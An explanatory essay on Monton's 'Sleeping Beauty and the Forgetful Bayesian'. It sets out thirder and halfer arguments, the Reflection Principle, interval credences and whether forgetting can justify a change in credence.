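# Monton's "Sleeping Beauty and the Forgetful Bayesian": memory loss and rational belief change

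## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and what did Monton say about it?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about rational belief. A woman takes part in an experiment involving a coin toss and a memory-erasing drug, and she wakes up not knowing what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Most philosophers who have published on the question answer 1/3 and are called thirders. Their main opponents, called halfers, answer 1/2.

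The puzzle became widely known through Adam Elga's 2000 paper, *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Elga credited the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had also discussed the case in 1997, giving reasons for both 1/2 and 1/3 without choosing between them. Elga argued for 1/3, and David Lewis replied in 2001 in favour of 1/2. Bradley Monton published a seven-page paper, *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, in January 2002. He agrees with Elga that the answer is 1/3 but disagrees about why, explaining it by the fact that Beauty has forgotten something.

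### The experiment

In Monton's version, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday, then send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. They toss a fair coin only after she is asleep again. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday; otherwise, they let her keep sleeping. Beauty knows the plan in advance.

A Tuesday waking would feel just like a Monday one, because the drug would have erased the only memory Beauty could use to tell them apart. So when she wakes on Monday, she cannot rule out that it is Tuesday. On Sunday she gives H, the proposition that the coin lands heads, a probability of 1/2. The puzzle is what probability she should give H when she wakes on Monday.

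The drug does not have to exist, because, as Elga points out, Beauty only has to believe the set-up is as described. But the timing of the drug matters. On Monday morning the experimenters have not yet given it to her, and she remembers Sunday perfectly well, so if she has forgotten anything by then, the drug did not cause it.

### Credence, conditionalization and self-locating belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is four times as likely as no rain. On the usual view, this person should also be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, the credences in them must add up to 1.

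Bayesians study belief in terms of credences. Under conditionalization, their standard rule for changing credences, the new credence in A after learning E should equal the old credence in A given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. The credence in every possibility that E rules out drops to zero, and the other credences are scaled up by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number drops their credence in one, three and five to zero, and their credence in six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The rule never changes the ratio between the credences in two possibilities that E leaves open. It also never lowers a credence of 1, because rescaling can't raise a credence of zero.

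Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), is John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, then realizing that he was that shopper. Perry already believed that some shopper was making a mess, and his new belief was "I am making a mess". "Today is Monday" is a belief of the same kind. Lewis and Monton call the content of such beliefs centred, and call propositions about what the world as a whole is like uncentred. Beauty could know every uncentred fact about the experiment, including that the coin landed tails and that she therefore wakes on both days, and still not know which day it is.

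Conditionalization doesn't work well for beliefs of this kind. At 11.30 a person may be certain that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later she has to give up that certainty, but the rule gives her no way to do so. Likewise, Beauty is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday, so her credence that it is Monday is zero, and conditionalizing on new evidence can't raise it. Neither camp can derive her Monday credences from her Sunday ones by conditionalization alone. Each needs a further principle, and they disagree largely about which one.

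### Elga's argument for 1/3

If the experimenters ran the experiment a thousand times, about 500 tosses would land heads, giving 500 wakings, and about 500 would land tails, giving 1,000. About a third of all wakings would therefore follow heads. This suggests that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, but about half of the tosses would land heads, and the count alone does not settle whether her credence should follow the share of wakings or the share of tosses.

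Elga's main argument avoids the counting. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

She is not woken on Tuesday if the coin lands heads, so these are all the cases. P denotes the credences she should have on waking.

If she now learned that the coin landed tails, only T1 and T2 would remain possible. The same uncentred propositions are true in both, and she has the same experiences, so she would have no reason to favour either and should give each a credence of 1/2. By conditionalization, her credence in T1 after learning tails should equal her current credence in T1 given tails. So P(T1 | T1 or T2) = 1/2, and therefore P(T1) = P(T2).

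If she instead learned that it was Monday, only H1 and T1 would remain possible. Elga argues that her credence in heads should not depend on whether the researchers toss the coin before or after the Monday waking, since they wake her on Monday in either case. (Monton's version puts the toss after the waking.) He concludes that, on learning that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, the chance that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Hence P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and P(H1) = P(T1).

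Putting the two results together:

P(H1) = P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/3.

H is true in H1 and in neither of the others, so Beauty's credence in H should be 1/3.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2

Lewis starts from the principle that only new relevant evidence, centred or uncentred, changes a credence. On waking, Beauty knows that she is in H1, T1 or T2, and Lewis holds that this is not relevant to whether the coin lands heads or tails. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, whatever the coin did. Her credence in H was 1/2 on Sunday, so it should stay at 1/2.

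The price comes when she learns that it is Monday. If heads gets 1/2 and T1 and T2 split the remainder evenly, her credences on waking are 1/2 in H1, 1/4 in T1 and 1/4 in T2. Conditionalizing on "it is Monday" removes T2 and rescales the other two:

P(H | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Lewis accepts this. The two positions then look like this:

| Beauty's credence in H | Elga | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
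| On Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| On learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Both columns contain something odd. On Elga's view, Beauty changes her mind about a coin merely because she woke up, as she knew she would. On Lewis's view, she ends up with credence 2/3 that a coin will land heads, even though she knows that it is fair and has not yet been tossed. The second result seems intuitively harder to accept, and Lewis has lost followers because of it. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reports that many regard the position as coherent but implausible. Some halfers, the "double halfers", avoid the 2/3 by keeping credence in H at 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday, but they must then give up ordinary conditionalization on that news.

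Lennart Ackermans also has a new argument that Lewis's position is inconsistent. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream before the time of each possible waking, including on a Tuesday after heads, when nobody will wake her. While she dreams, she has learned nothing that bears on the coin, so by Lewis's principle her credence in heads is 1/2. But she must divide that 1/2 between "heads and Monday" and "heads and Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she rules out "heads and Tuesday", and her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she started with 1/4 in each of the four combinations of coin and day, it falls to 1/3. A Lewisian can reply that the original Beauty does not dream, or that rules of rationality do not apply to dreamers. Ackermans answers that this means giving up the idea that evidence alone determines which credences are permissible. That seems a real drawback, though a minor one for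 a halfer who never held the idea.

The dream argument is an objection to Lewis's claim that waking gives Beauty no relevant evidence about how the coin landed. It does not dispute the principle that only new relevant evidence changes credence. Monton argues against that principle and does not challenge Lewis's claim.

### The Reflection Principle

Elga's answer conflicts with the Reflection Principle, a rule that the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Ned Hall pointed out this conflict to Elga. The principle requires a person's present credence in a proposition, given that her later credence in it will be x, to be x. So if she is certain that her credence tomorrow will be x, it should be x now.

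It rests on the idea that a reasonable person does not hold an opinion while foreseeing that she will abandon it by tomorrow whatever happens. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. Suppose the forecaster's procedures for handling overnight data will bring the figure below 20% by morning, whatever the data are. We can then tell that something is wrong with the procedures without waiting to see whether it rains.

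Reflection is also closely tied to conditionalization. If someone is sure to update by that rule, her credence today is an average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before looking at a tossed coin, for example, she thinks she is equally likely to end up with credence 1 or credence 0 in heads, and the average is her current credence of 1/2. If every credence she might have tomorrow were 1/3, her credence today would also have to be 1/3.

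On Sunday, Beauty's credence in H is 1/2. She has followed Elga's argument, so she is certain that her credence in H will be 1/3 on Monday. Under Reflection, she should therefore adopt 1/3 at once, even though the coin is fair, nobody has tossed it yet, and she knows what day it is. That would be absurd, so Elga concludes that the principle is false.

Defenders of Reflection can answer many such examples by restricting the rule, since nobody should defer to the opinions she will have when drunk, for instance. Elga therefore argues against a version that applies only if the person will neither receive new information nor suffer a "cognitive mishap" before her opinion changes. By Elga's definition, new information has to rule out some way the world might have been, and waking up on Monday rules out none. Beauty has not suffered a mishap by then either, because she is given the drug later. So,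 according to Elga, a perfectly rational person can foresee a change in her own credence that neither new information nor a mishap will explain.

Lewis's view also conflicts with Reflection in some versions of the problem. Beauty's credence in H is 1/2 on Sunday, and she expects it to be 1/2 when she wakes, which obeys the principle. But in some versions the experimenters also tell her, later on Monday, what day it is. If she knows on Sunday that they will, then on Lewis's view she is certain that her credence in H will rise to 2/3 the next day, even though it is still 1/2 on Sunday.

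### Monton's three claims

Monton argues that Beauty has already forgotten something when she wakes on Monday, and that the drug didn't cause it. She knew what day it was on Sunday, but she doesn't know on Monday. Monton calls such a person a "forgetful Bayesian", someone who would follow the Bayesian rules perfectly except that she sometimes forgets.

Monton then makes three claims. First, Elga's argument has a gap, because it assumes that Beauty has an exact credence when she wakes, and a defender of Reflection could give her a range of credence instead. Second, that defence also fails, and Monton concludes that Reflection should not bind people where forgetting is involved. Third, Lewis's premise is false, because losing evidence can change a credence just as gaining it can.

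Monton accepts 1/3 despite the gap in Elga's argument for it, and admits to having no direct argument for that answer. The paper supports it indirectly by arguing that, if the three claims hold, neither the clash with Reflection nor Lewis's argument is a reason to reject 1/3.

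## Could Beauty keep to Reflection by having a range of credence?

Elga's case against the Reflection Principle requires Beauty to have an exact credence of 1/3 in H on Monday. If she has no exact credence then, her Sunday credence of 1/2 may not violate the principle. Monton develops this defence for van Fraassen, starting from van Fraassen's remarks about forgetting what one had for breakfast.

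### The croissant

William Talbott argued in 1991 that Reflection fails in cases of ordinary forgetting. In Monton's version of the example, van Fraassen had a croissant this morning and is nearly certain of it. He does not normally eat croissants, and he expects to have forgotten this one a year from now. If he will then think it improbable that he had a croissant on this date, Reflection requires him to think it improbable now.

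Van Fraassen replies that he will not think it improbable that he ate a croissant on a given day. He says that a year from now he will have a definite opinion about how many croissants he was eating per week, but no opinion about any particular day.

Some Bayesians represent a state like this with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function gives every proposition an exact probability, and the person's opinion about a proposition is the range of values the functions give it, called an interval credence. Someone who thinks rain is at least twice and at most three times as likely as no rain has the interval [2/3, 3/4] for rain, and someone with no opinion about the croissant has [0, 1].

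Van Fraassen also widened his principle to cover such opinions. Under the General Reflection Principle, a person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range spanned by the opinions she thinks she may come to have about it. *The Day of the Dolphins* (van Fraassen 2005) illustrates a violation with someone buying a lottery ticket. She says that whichever digit the number ends in, she won't expect to win, yet she feels lucky and expects to win now. The croissant eater, by contrast, satisfies the principle whatever he thinks today, because every credence lies in [0, 1].

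The reply seems a little too simple. If he has a definite opinion about how often he ate croissants, he seems to have an opinion about any given day too. For example, if he remembers eating them on about one day in ten, he would surely think he probably had none on a given day, and he would turn down an even-money bet that he had one.

### A range for Beauty

Monton applies the same treatment to Beauty. If she knew on waking that it was Monday, her credence in H would be 1/2. If she knew it was Tuesday, her credence would be 0, because the experimenters wake her on Tuesday only after tails. She knows neither, so on van Fraassen's approach her opinion about H should be the range [0, 1/2]. Her Sunday credence of 1/2 lies in that range, so she satisfies General Reflection.

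It is at the top of the range, but van Fraassen defines the limits so that only a value outside them breaks the rule. He relies on endpoints in the same way in the later *The Day of the Dolphins*, which describes an "epistemic marriage" in which two people agree to pool their opinions. One has credence 0.01 in reincarnation and the other 0.99. If they planned to settle on 0.5, each would foresee changing their present opinion, which breaks Reflection. Van Fraassen therefore has them adopt the range from 0.01 to 0.99, with each partner's old credence at one end.

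In the same paper, van Fraassen writes that anyone who is sure of having a certain opinion in the future must have it now, which seems to count against Beauty's range. Read strictly, this would require Beauty to be vague on Sunday about a fair coin, since she is sure that she will be vague on Monday. But the couple also know before the wedding that they will become vague, and van Fraassen does not ask them to become vague early. The remark comes in a passage about exact credences and should probably be read as applying only to them.

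A more serious worry is that Beauty satisfies the wording of Reflection but little of its purpose. Van Fraassen's forecaster was at fault because anyone could foresee which way the figure would move overnight. Beauty can likewise foresee that her opinion will spread only downwards from 1/2. For exact credences, van Fraassen derives the stricter requirement that today's credence equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible ones. If none of those is above 1/2, their average can be 1/2 only if all the weight falls on 1/2 itself. The range escapes this requirement because the general principle is weaker for vague opinions.

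### The gap in Elga's argument

Elga's argument assumes that Beauty's state of belief on waking should be a single credence function. As Monton points out, Elga begins by letting P be the credence function she ought to have on waking, and then argues that P(H1) = P(T1) = P(T2), where H1 is heads and Monday, T1 is tails and Monday, and T2 is tails and Tuesday. If many functions make up her state of belief, there is no single P for the argument to be about, so it cannot show that the range [0, 1/2] is wrong.

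A thirder can narrow this gap by applying Elga's two steps to each function in the set. The working that follows is not Monton's. Let m be the probability that a function gives to its being Monday. Given Monday, the function gives H a probability of 1/2, and given Tuesday it gives H zero, so

P(H) = m × 1/2 + (1 − m) × 0 = m/2.

As m runs from 0 to 1, this produces the range [0, 1/2]. Each function also gives m/2 to T1 and 1 − m to T2. So every function in the set makes H1 and T1 equally probable, as Elga does, but only one makes T1 and T2 equally probable. For that function m/2 = 1 − m, so m is 2/3 and P(H) is 1/3. If Elga is right that Beauty should divide her credence evenly between the two days on learning that the coin landed tails, only that function is acceptable and the range shrinks to the single value 1/3.

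So van Fraassen's defender has to reject the even split to keep the range. The defender can say that having no reason to favour either day leaves Beauty without a definite opinion, rather than with a credence of 1/2 in each. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, makes a similar complaint about a principle that Elga used in a later paper. Weatherson argues that adopting an indifference principle normally means confusing uncertainty with risk. A person who bets on a fair coin faces a risk because she knows the chances, but Beauty does not know the chance that today is Monday.

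In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga explains the appeal of vague opinions. Even someone with any number of computers and brain upgrades would seem to go wrong in having a very precise credence that there is a God, because the evidence does not support one. Elga nevertheless concludes that credences should be exact. Monton leaves that general question open and objects to Beauty's range on a narrower point.

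### Learning what day it is

Suppose van Fraassen has reached the later date and has no opinion about the croissant. He then discovers that a stalker has been filming him for years. The videos are stamped with the time and date, he confirms that they are reliable, and one shows him eating a croissant on the day in question. He should then become confident that he ate it.

On the usual method, which van Fraassen endorses, a person with a set of functions conditionalizes each of them on the new evidence. But conditionalization cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, and the set includes a function that gives the croissant 0 and one that gives it 1. So his opinion is still [0, 1] after he watches the video. Monton notes that in 1998 he and Alan Hájek made a similar criticism of van Fraassen's account of agnosticism.

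Monton thinks the same thing happens to Beauty. When she learns that it is Monday, she should have a definite credence in H above zero, whether Elga's 1/2 or Lewis's 2/3. But Monton argues that if her opinion starts at [0, 1/2], conditionalizing will leave her with a range that still includes 0, or with exactly 0.

The formula m/2 shows that this is a mistake, at least if she is certain of the news. A function that gives Monday a probability of m gives "heads and Monday" m/2. When Beauty conditionalizes it on Monday, its new value for H is

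(m/2) / m = 1/2.

This holds for every m above 0. The only exception is the function with m = 0, which treats it as certain that today is Tuesday. It cannot be conditionalized on Monday, because that would mean dividing by zero. It is sensible to discard it, and the defender could have left it out from the start, since Beauty is not certain that it is Tuesday. Her range on waking is then (0, 1/2], which excludes 0. Her Sunday credence still lies inside this range, so she still satisfies General Reflection, and learning that it is Monday takes her to exactly 1/2. Monton's result would need a function that gave H zero while allowing that it might be Monday. His own premise that she would give H 1/2 if she knew it was Monday excludes any such function.

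The objection does succeed if the news is less than certain. Suppose Beauty sees a calendar that shows the right day 99% of the time, and it reads "Monday". By Bayes's theorem, a function that started with m now gives Monday

0.99m / (0.99m + 0.01(1 − m)) = 99m / (98m + 1),

and gives H half of that. Some examples:

| Probability of Monday on waking (m) | H on waking | H after certain news of Monday | H after the calendar reads "Monday" |
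|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Each function between the extremes moves in the right direction, but the range as a whole does not change. For any value just above zero, some function started low enough to end up there. Seeing more calendars would not help, however many there were. Beauty would have strong evidence that it was Monday, but her opinion about H would be the same as before. The same problem applies to the videotape, since even a reliable recording leaves some small chance of error.

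Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives a general version of this problem. Suppose that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and that someone with no further information has a credence of [0, 1] in "all green". She draws marbles one at a time, putting each back before drawing again. After four billion green marbles in a row, her credence is still [0, 1]. Rinard adds that starting from (0, 1), without the endpoints, makes no difference. So Monton was right that such ranges obstruct learning, but his explanation, that a credence of zero can never change, is incomplete, because credence functions that start very close to zero are enough to cause the problem.

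Narrowing the range would let Beauty learn from the calendar, but she would break General Reflection again. If her functions all assigned Monday a credence between 0.01 and 0.99, her credence in H on waking would range from 0.005 to 0.495, and the calendar would raise the bottom of the range to 0.25. But her range on waking would exclude 1/2, which violates General Reflection. The defence needs functions that assign Monday a credence of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, because only they bring the range up to 1/2. Those functions would also stop her from learning that it was Tuesday, since a calendar reading "Tuesday" would leave the top of her range at 1/2.

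Another of Rinard's arguments makes it hard to justify keeping such functions. If one urn holds a million marbles, all green except one, and a second holds marbles of unknown colours, you should be more confident of drawing green from the first. So every function in your set must give green from the second urn a probability below 999,999/1,000,000, and your opinion about it cannot be (0, 1). Beauty should likewise be less confident that it is Monday than that a marble from the first urn will be green. Then m is below 0.999999 on every function, her range for H stops below 0.4999995, and her Sunday credence of 1/2 lies outside it. Even a gap this small violates General Reflection. A defender would have to say that Beauty is so ignorant of the day that she cannot make even this comparison, which is hard to believe.

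### Updating in some other way

Van Fraassen does not think that rational people must always conditionalize, so he could look for another way for Beauty to update. One of the two that Monton considers comes from the statistician Peter Walley, who set out a different treatment of vague opinions in 1991. According to Monton, it implies that a person whose range for H is [0, 1/2] will refuse every bet on H, whatever the payoff. Beauty would turn down a bet on heads at a million to one, which would be absurd. Removing 0 from the range does not help, because for any given bet the range still contains values too low to make it worth taking. However, Monton is objecting to what a range means on Walley's account, and he does not show that the updating method fails.

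The second option is a model of van Fraassen's own, in which a probability can rise from zero. Monton replies that van Fraassen reserves it for rather serious contexts, and a case about breakfast is presumably not one of them. More importantly, the model can raise a probability from zero only if the new information itself had a probability of zero. It was very unlikely that a stalker had been filming van Fraassen, but the probability was not zero. The model would not help Beauty either, because even a function that is certain it is Tuesday gives her calendar a 1% chance of reading "Monday". Monton allows that some other alternative might work, but says that he could not think of one.

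### Shangri-La

In 2003, Frank Arntzenius described a different kind of forgetting, which raises doubts about whether vagueness is the right response to memory loss. In the version in Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009), monks toss a fair coin to choose the route by which they will escort a traveller to Shangri-La. If it lands heads, they take her by the mountains, and she keeps her memories of them. If it lands tails, they take her by the sea and replace her memories of it with false memories of mountains.

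A traveller crossing the mountains is certain that the coin landed heads. She knows that after she arrives she will have the same memories whichever route she took, and that her credence in heads will fall to 1/2. By Reflection, her credence should already be 1/2 while she is looking at the mountains.

Van Fraassen's answer to the croissant example could be extended to this case. If the traveller's opinion became completely vague when she arrived, she would satisfy General Reflection. But a second traveller, who never looks out during the journey, has a credence of 1/2 in heads throughout. In Shangri-La, neither has any evidence about the toss except that a fair coin decided the route. If the traveller who never looked should have a credence of 1/2, it is hard to see why the one who saw the mountains should have no opinion.

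This seems decisive about Shangri-La, where the travellers can fall back on a known chance. It is less decisive about Beauty, who has lost track of the day, because no coin toss decides whether today is Monday or Tuesday. Someone who shares Weatherson's doubts about indifference could accept 1/2 for both travellers and still hold that Beauty's credence should be vague. But they could no longer defend Reflection by arguing that people who forget something generally end up with vague opinions.

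### Singer's defence of the range

Daniel Singer argued for the range [0, 1/2] in 2014, though not as a way to save Reflection. Singer thinks Beauty's evidence is incomplete when she wakes, so it does not warrant an exact credence of either 1/3 or 1/2. The range contains both, and Singer argues that it accounts for many of the intuitions behind the traditional answers.

The argument uses an analogy from *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (Bovens 2010), which compares Beauty with Judy, the heroine of an older puzzle by van Fraassen. Judy is somewhere in an area with a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters quadrant and a Second Company quadrant. She thinks all four quadrants are equally likely. A reliable source then tells her something about where she would be if she were in Red. In the limiting case, this rules out the Red Second Company quadrant. In Beauty's case,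 coin and day also make four combinations, and waking up rules out "heads and Tuesday". If Judy removes one quadrant and rescales, her credence in Red falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is the thirder's figure for heads.

Bovens also describes a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which Beauty learns the waking schedule during the experiment instead of beforehand. Singer argues that her credence in this variant should be the range [0, 1/2], and that the same answer applies to Elga's original case. A later paper in *Synthese* replies that the variant leaves out an important detail. According to the reply, once that detail is added, either Beauty does not have to adopt [0, 1/2] or the variant is no longer similar enough to Elga's case. The reply also disputes some of Singer's other assumptions.

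Even if the reply is correct, it defeats only the analogy. Someone could still reach [0, 1/2] directly by refusing to give Monday any particular probability. But they would face the problem of the calendar, and giving up Reflection would not remove it.

### Restricting the principle

The remaining option is to let Beauty have an exact credence and change the principle. Briggs proposes a rule called Qualified Reflection. It keeps van Fraassen's original requirement but applies it only if the person is certain of two things:

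- she will update by conditionalizing on whatever she learns, and
- what she learns will be true.

Briggs proves this rule from the axioms of probability and three idealizing assumptions: the person knows her own credences, the things she might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and she is certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

Someone who expects to lose memories fails the first condition. In Briggs's version of Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget it. You will remember only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.10. Since you do not expect to reach that credence by conditionalizing, Qualified Reflection does not require you to adopt it now. The traveller to Shangri-La fails the same condition because she expects to stop trusting her memories of the mountains,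 even though she keeps them.

Briggs also has a formula, Distorted Reflection, for cases in which the conditions fail. It subtracts from your later credence the amount by which you expect it to be too high. Say your credence in spaghetti is 0.99 now and will be 0.10 later. The later figure will be too low by 0.89, and correcting for this returns you to 0.99. Your future credence is therefore no evidence about tonight's dinner, and you should ignore it. Van Fraassen considered this attitude towards one's future opinions and asked what would be the point of forming them. The question is easy to answer, because an estimate of 10% will be useful once you have forgotten the meal, even though it is no use to you while you are eating it.

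Van Fraassen originally supported Reflection with a betting argument. A person who breaks the rule will accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that is sure to lose her money. Briggs accepts that such bets exist but denies that they always expose incoherent beliefs. Here they expose what Briggs calls self-doubt, in which the person suspects that her later beliefs will be faulty and may well be right.

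Applying Qualified Reflection to Beauty takes a further step, because she is uncertain about the day as well as the coin. But the first condition seems to fail for her too, since she knows on Sunday that she will not reach her Monday credences by conditionalizing alone. She can therefore have a credence of 1/2 in H on Sunday and expect it to be 1/3 the next day, with no need for a range. This holds whether or not Monton is right that she has forgotten something.

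## Can forgetting justify a change in credence?

Against Lewis's premise that only new relevant evidence changes a credence, Monton offers a counterexample in which someone forgets something.

### Fred's broken clock

Fred wakes from a very long sleep in a windowless room. His clock, which he trusts, reads 11 a.m., so he is confident that it is light outside. He then drops the clock, it shatters, and in the excitement he forgets whether it read 11 a.m. or 11 p.m. It would be dark at 11 p.m., so he becomes less confident that it is light.

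On Lewis's view, Fred has new evidence that the clock read either 11 a.m. or 11 p.m. But his confidence falls because he has lost his belief that it read 11 a.m. Learning the weaker claim could not have lowered his confidence. When his credence in "11 a.m." was 1, his credence in "11 a.m. or 11 p.m." was also 1, and conditionalizing on a claim with a credence of 1 leaves every other credence unchanged.

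Lewis similarly describes Beauty's evidence on waking as "H1 or T1 or T2". Someone who had kept track of the day would know something stronger, "H1 or T1". Beauty has to include T2 (tails and Tuesday) as a possibility because she no longer knows what day it is.

Fred's case differs from Beauty's in that whether it is light outside depends on the time, whereas how a coin landed does not depend on what day it is. A Lewisian could allow that losing track of the time changes Fred's opinions about the present, but deny that it could change Beauty's opinion about a coin. We can answer this objection with an addition to the story that is not Monton's. Suppose that as Fred reads the clock he hears a bell, which rings every night at 11 p.m. but rings at 11 a.m. only if the town won last year's cup. As long as he remembers "11 a.m.", he is sure that the town won. Once he forgets, the bell no longer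 proves it, and his credence should fall, even though the result of last year's cup does not depend on what time it is now.

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) gives a simpler case of forgetting. Someone sees a fair coin land heads and later forgets the outcome, though she always knows what time it is. Her credence in heads drops from 1 to 1/2, a change that conditionalization cannot produce. Together, these examples seem to refute Lewis's premise as he stated it.

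### A narrower premise

A halfer can repair the premise by saying that a person's credence should stay the same if they neither gain nor lose relevant evidence. Fred is then no longer a counterexample, but the halfer has to show that Beauty loses no relevant evidence, as well as that she gains none.

It is hard to work out what Beauty would believe if she had lost no memories, because a person who lost nothing would not wake up in her state. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) works out what an ideal reasoner would believe, using a version of conditionalization that allows for the passage of time. Under this rule, her new credence in a proposition A equals her old credence that A would be true after the update, given that her new evidence would be true then. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that it will be Monday when she next wakes. So under the rule,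 on Monday she should be certain that it is Monday, and her credence that the coin landed heads should still be 1/2. Schwarz calls this position "steadfast halfing" and notes that Patrick Hawley defended it in 2013.

Lewis's Beauty, by contrast, is unsure what day it is, and her credence in H rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. The narrower premise applies to her only if she has lost no information. But then she should already know that it is Monday, and being told so should leave her credence at 1/2.

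The halfer could still say that what she has lost is irrelevant to the coin, because most of our opinions don't change as time passes. Ackermans gives the example of someone who knows at noon that it is noon, and five minutes later still has the same credence in some unrelated matter. The day of the week is normally irrelevant to a coin toss too, but it matters once Beauty is awake, because if it is Tuesday, the coin must have landed tails.

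### Two explanations of the change

Elga also explains the change in credence by the relevance of the day, but he does not appeal to forgetting. On his account, Beauty goes from treating her location in time as irrelevant to H on Sunday to treating it as relevant on Monday. Her credence in H on Monday is then a weighted average of her credence given that it is Monday, which is 1/2, and her credence given that it is Tuesday, which is 0, so it is below 1/2.

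Monton objects that the day was already relevant on Sunday. If Beauty had thought on Sunday that it was Tuesday, her credence in H would have been 0. If she had had no idea what day it was and had given each day of the week a credence of 1/7, her credence in H would have been

(6 × 1/2 + 1 × 0) / 7 = 3/7.

So her credence on Sunday is 1/2 partly because she knows that it is Sunday.

The calculation is correct, but it does not apply to relevance as Elga defines it. By his definition, Beauty counts her location as relevant only if supposing that it is some particular time, one she thinks it might be now, would change her credence in H. On Sunday she may be unsure whether it is 1.01 or 1.02, but her credence in H is 1/2 either way. She is certain that it is not Tuesday, so what she would believe on a Tuesday does not count.

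However, the definition leaves little difference between the two explanations. Beauty's location becomes relevant in Elga's sense because she now thinks it might be Tuesday, which is what Monton means by saying that she has forgotten the day. Monton argues that she has a credence of 1/2 in H on Sunday, when she knows the day, and would also have 1/2 on Monday if she knew the day then. He concludes that her ignorance of the day justifies the change. Lewis would reject the second step, because on his view she would have a credence of 2/3 in H on learning that it was Monday. Even if we grant that step, forgetting is only part of the explanation. Forgetting the day affects Beauty's credence in H because the experimenters wake her on Tuesday only after tails, whereas someone who loses track of the day on holiday does not change their mind about coins.

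### Has Beauty forgotten anything by Monday?

Elga holds that Beauty has suffered no cognitive mishap when she wakes on Monday, because she is given the drug later. But Monton gives two arguments that she has forgotten something.

One argument that Beauty forgets uses Lewis's way of modelling belief. Her "doxastic alternatives" are the people-at-a-time she might be now, for all she believes. On Sunday, it is Sunday for all of them. If she had forgotten nothing by Monday, it would then be Monday for all of them. But for some of them it is Tuesday, so she has forgotten something. When van Fraassen forgets his croissant, he can no longer rule out certain ways the world might have been, whereas Beauty can no longer rule out certain times it might be now.

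It still seems odd to call this forgetting. Beauty never knew that it was Monday, so she can't have forgotten that. On Sunday she knew that it was Sunday, and she still remembers that it was Sunday when she fell asleep.

Monton gives an example in a footnote for readers who are not convinced. Suppose that Beauty falls asleep at 11 p.m. on Sunday and that the experimenters wake her from 9 to 10 a.m. on Monday, and at the same time on Tuesday if the coin lands tails. We can divide time into "Tays", which run from 11 a.m. to 11 a.m., instead of days. The first Tay starts on Sunday morning and ends on Monday morning. When Beauty falls asleep, she knows that it is the first Tay. When she wakes at 9 a.m. on Monday, it is still the first Tay, but she no longer knows this. So she has lost a belief that she held on Sunday and that is still true.

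This answers the complaint that Beauty had nothing to forget, but it may prove less than Monton wants. Suppose someone starts reading at 10 a.m. in a room with no clock, knowing that it is morning. At 11.50 it is still morning, but she is no longer sure of it. She too has lost a true belief, but nothing is wrong with her memory. We would say that she had lost track of the time, not that she had forgotten it was morning. The Tay argument shows that Beauty has lost information, which is all Monton needs against Lewis's premise, but not that she has suffered a mishap in Elga's sense.

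The drug matters on Monday only because Beauty cannot rule out that she has already taken it. Schwarz thinks this possibility is enough to change what she should believe. In Schwarz's version, the experimenters erase her memory only if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, nobody interferes with her, and she would be right to the extent that she stayed certain it was Monday, but only by luck, since she does not know how the coin landed. So she should doubt that it is Monday even if her memory has worked perfectly.

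### Malfunction, or not knowing the time?

Frank Arntzenius's *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* directly followed Monton's paper in the same issue of *Analysis*. He treated Beauty as someone who knows that her mind may malfunction. Schwarz reports that Arntzenius recognized the case for steadfast halfing but noted that it seems to ignore this threat. Arntzenius concluded that Beauty should have no definite credence in H, and that we should distinguish the odds at which she should bet from her beliefs.

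A bet described by Halpern shows why Beauty's betting odds can differ from her credence. Every time she wakes, she guesses how the coin landed and wins $1 if she is right. If she always guesses tails, she has a 1/2 chance of winning twice, so she wins $1 on average. If she always guesses heads, she wins only $0.50 on average. Even if her credence in heads is 1/2, she should bet as though tails were twice as likely as heads, because a correct guess of tails pays twice. If the bet paid only once per experiment, she would have no reason to prefer either guess.

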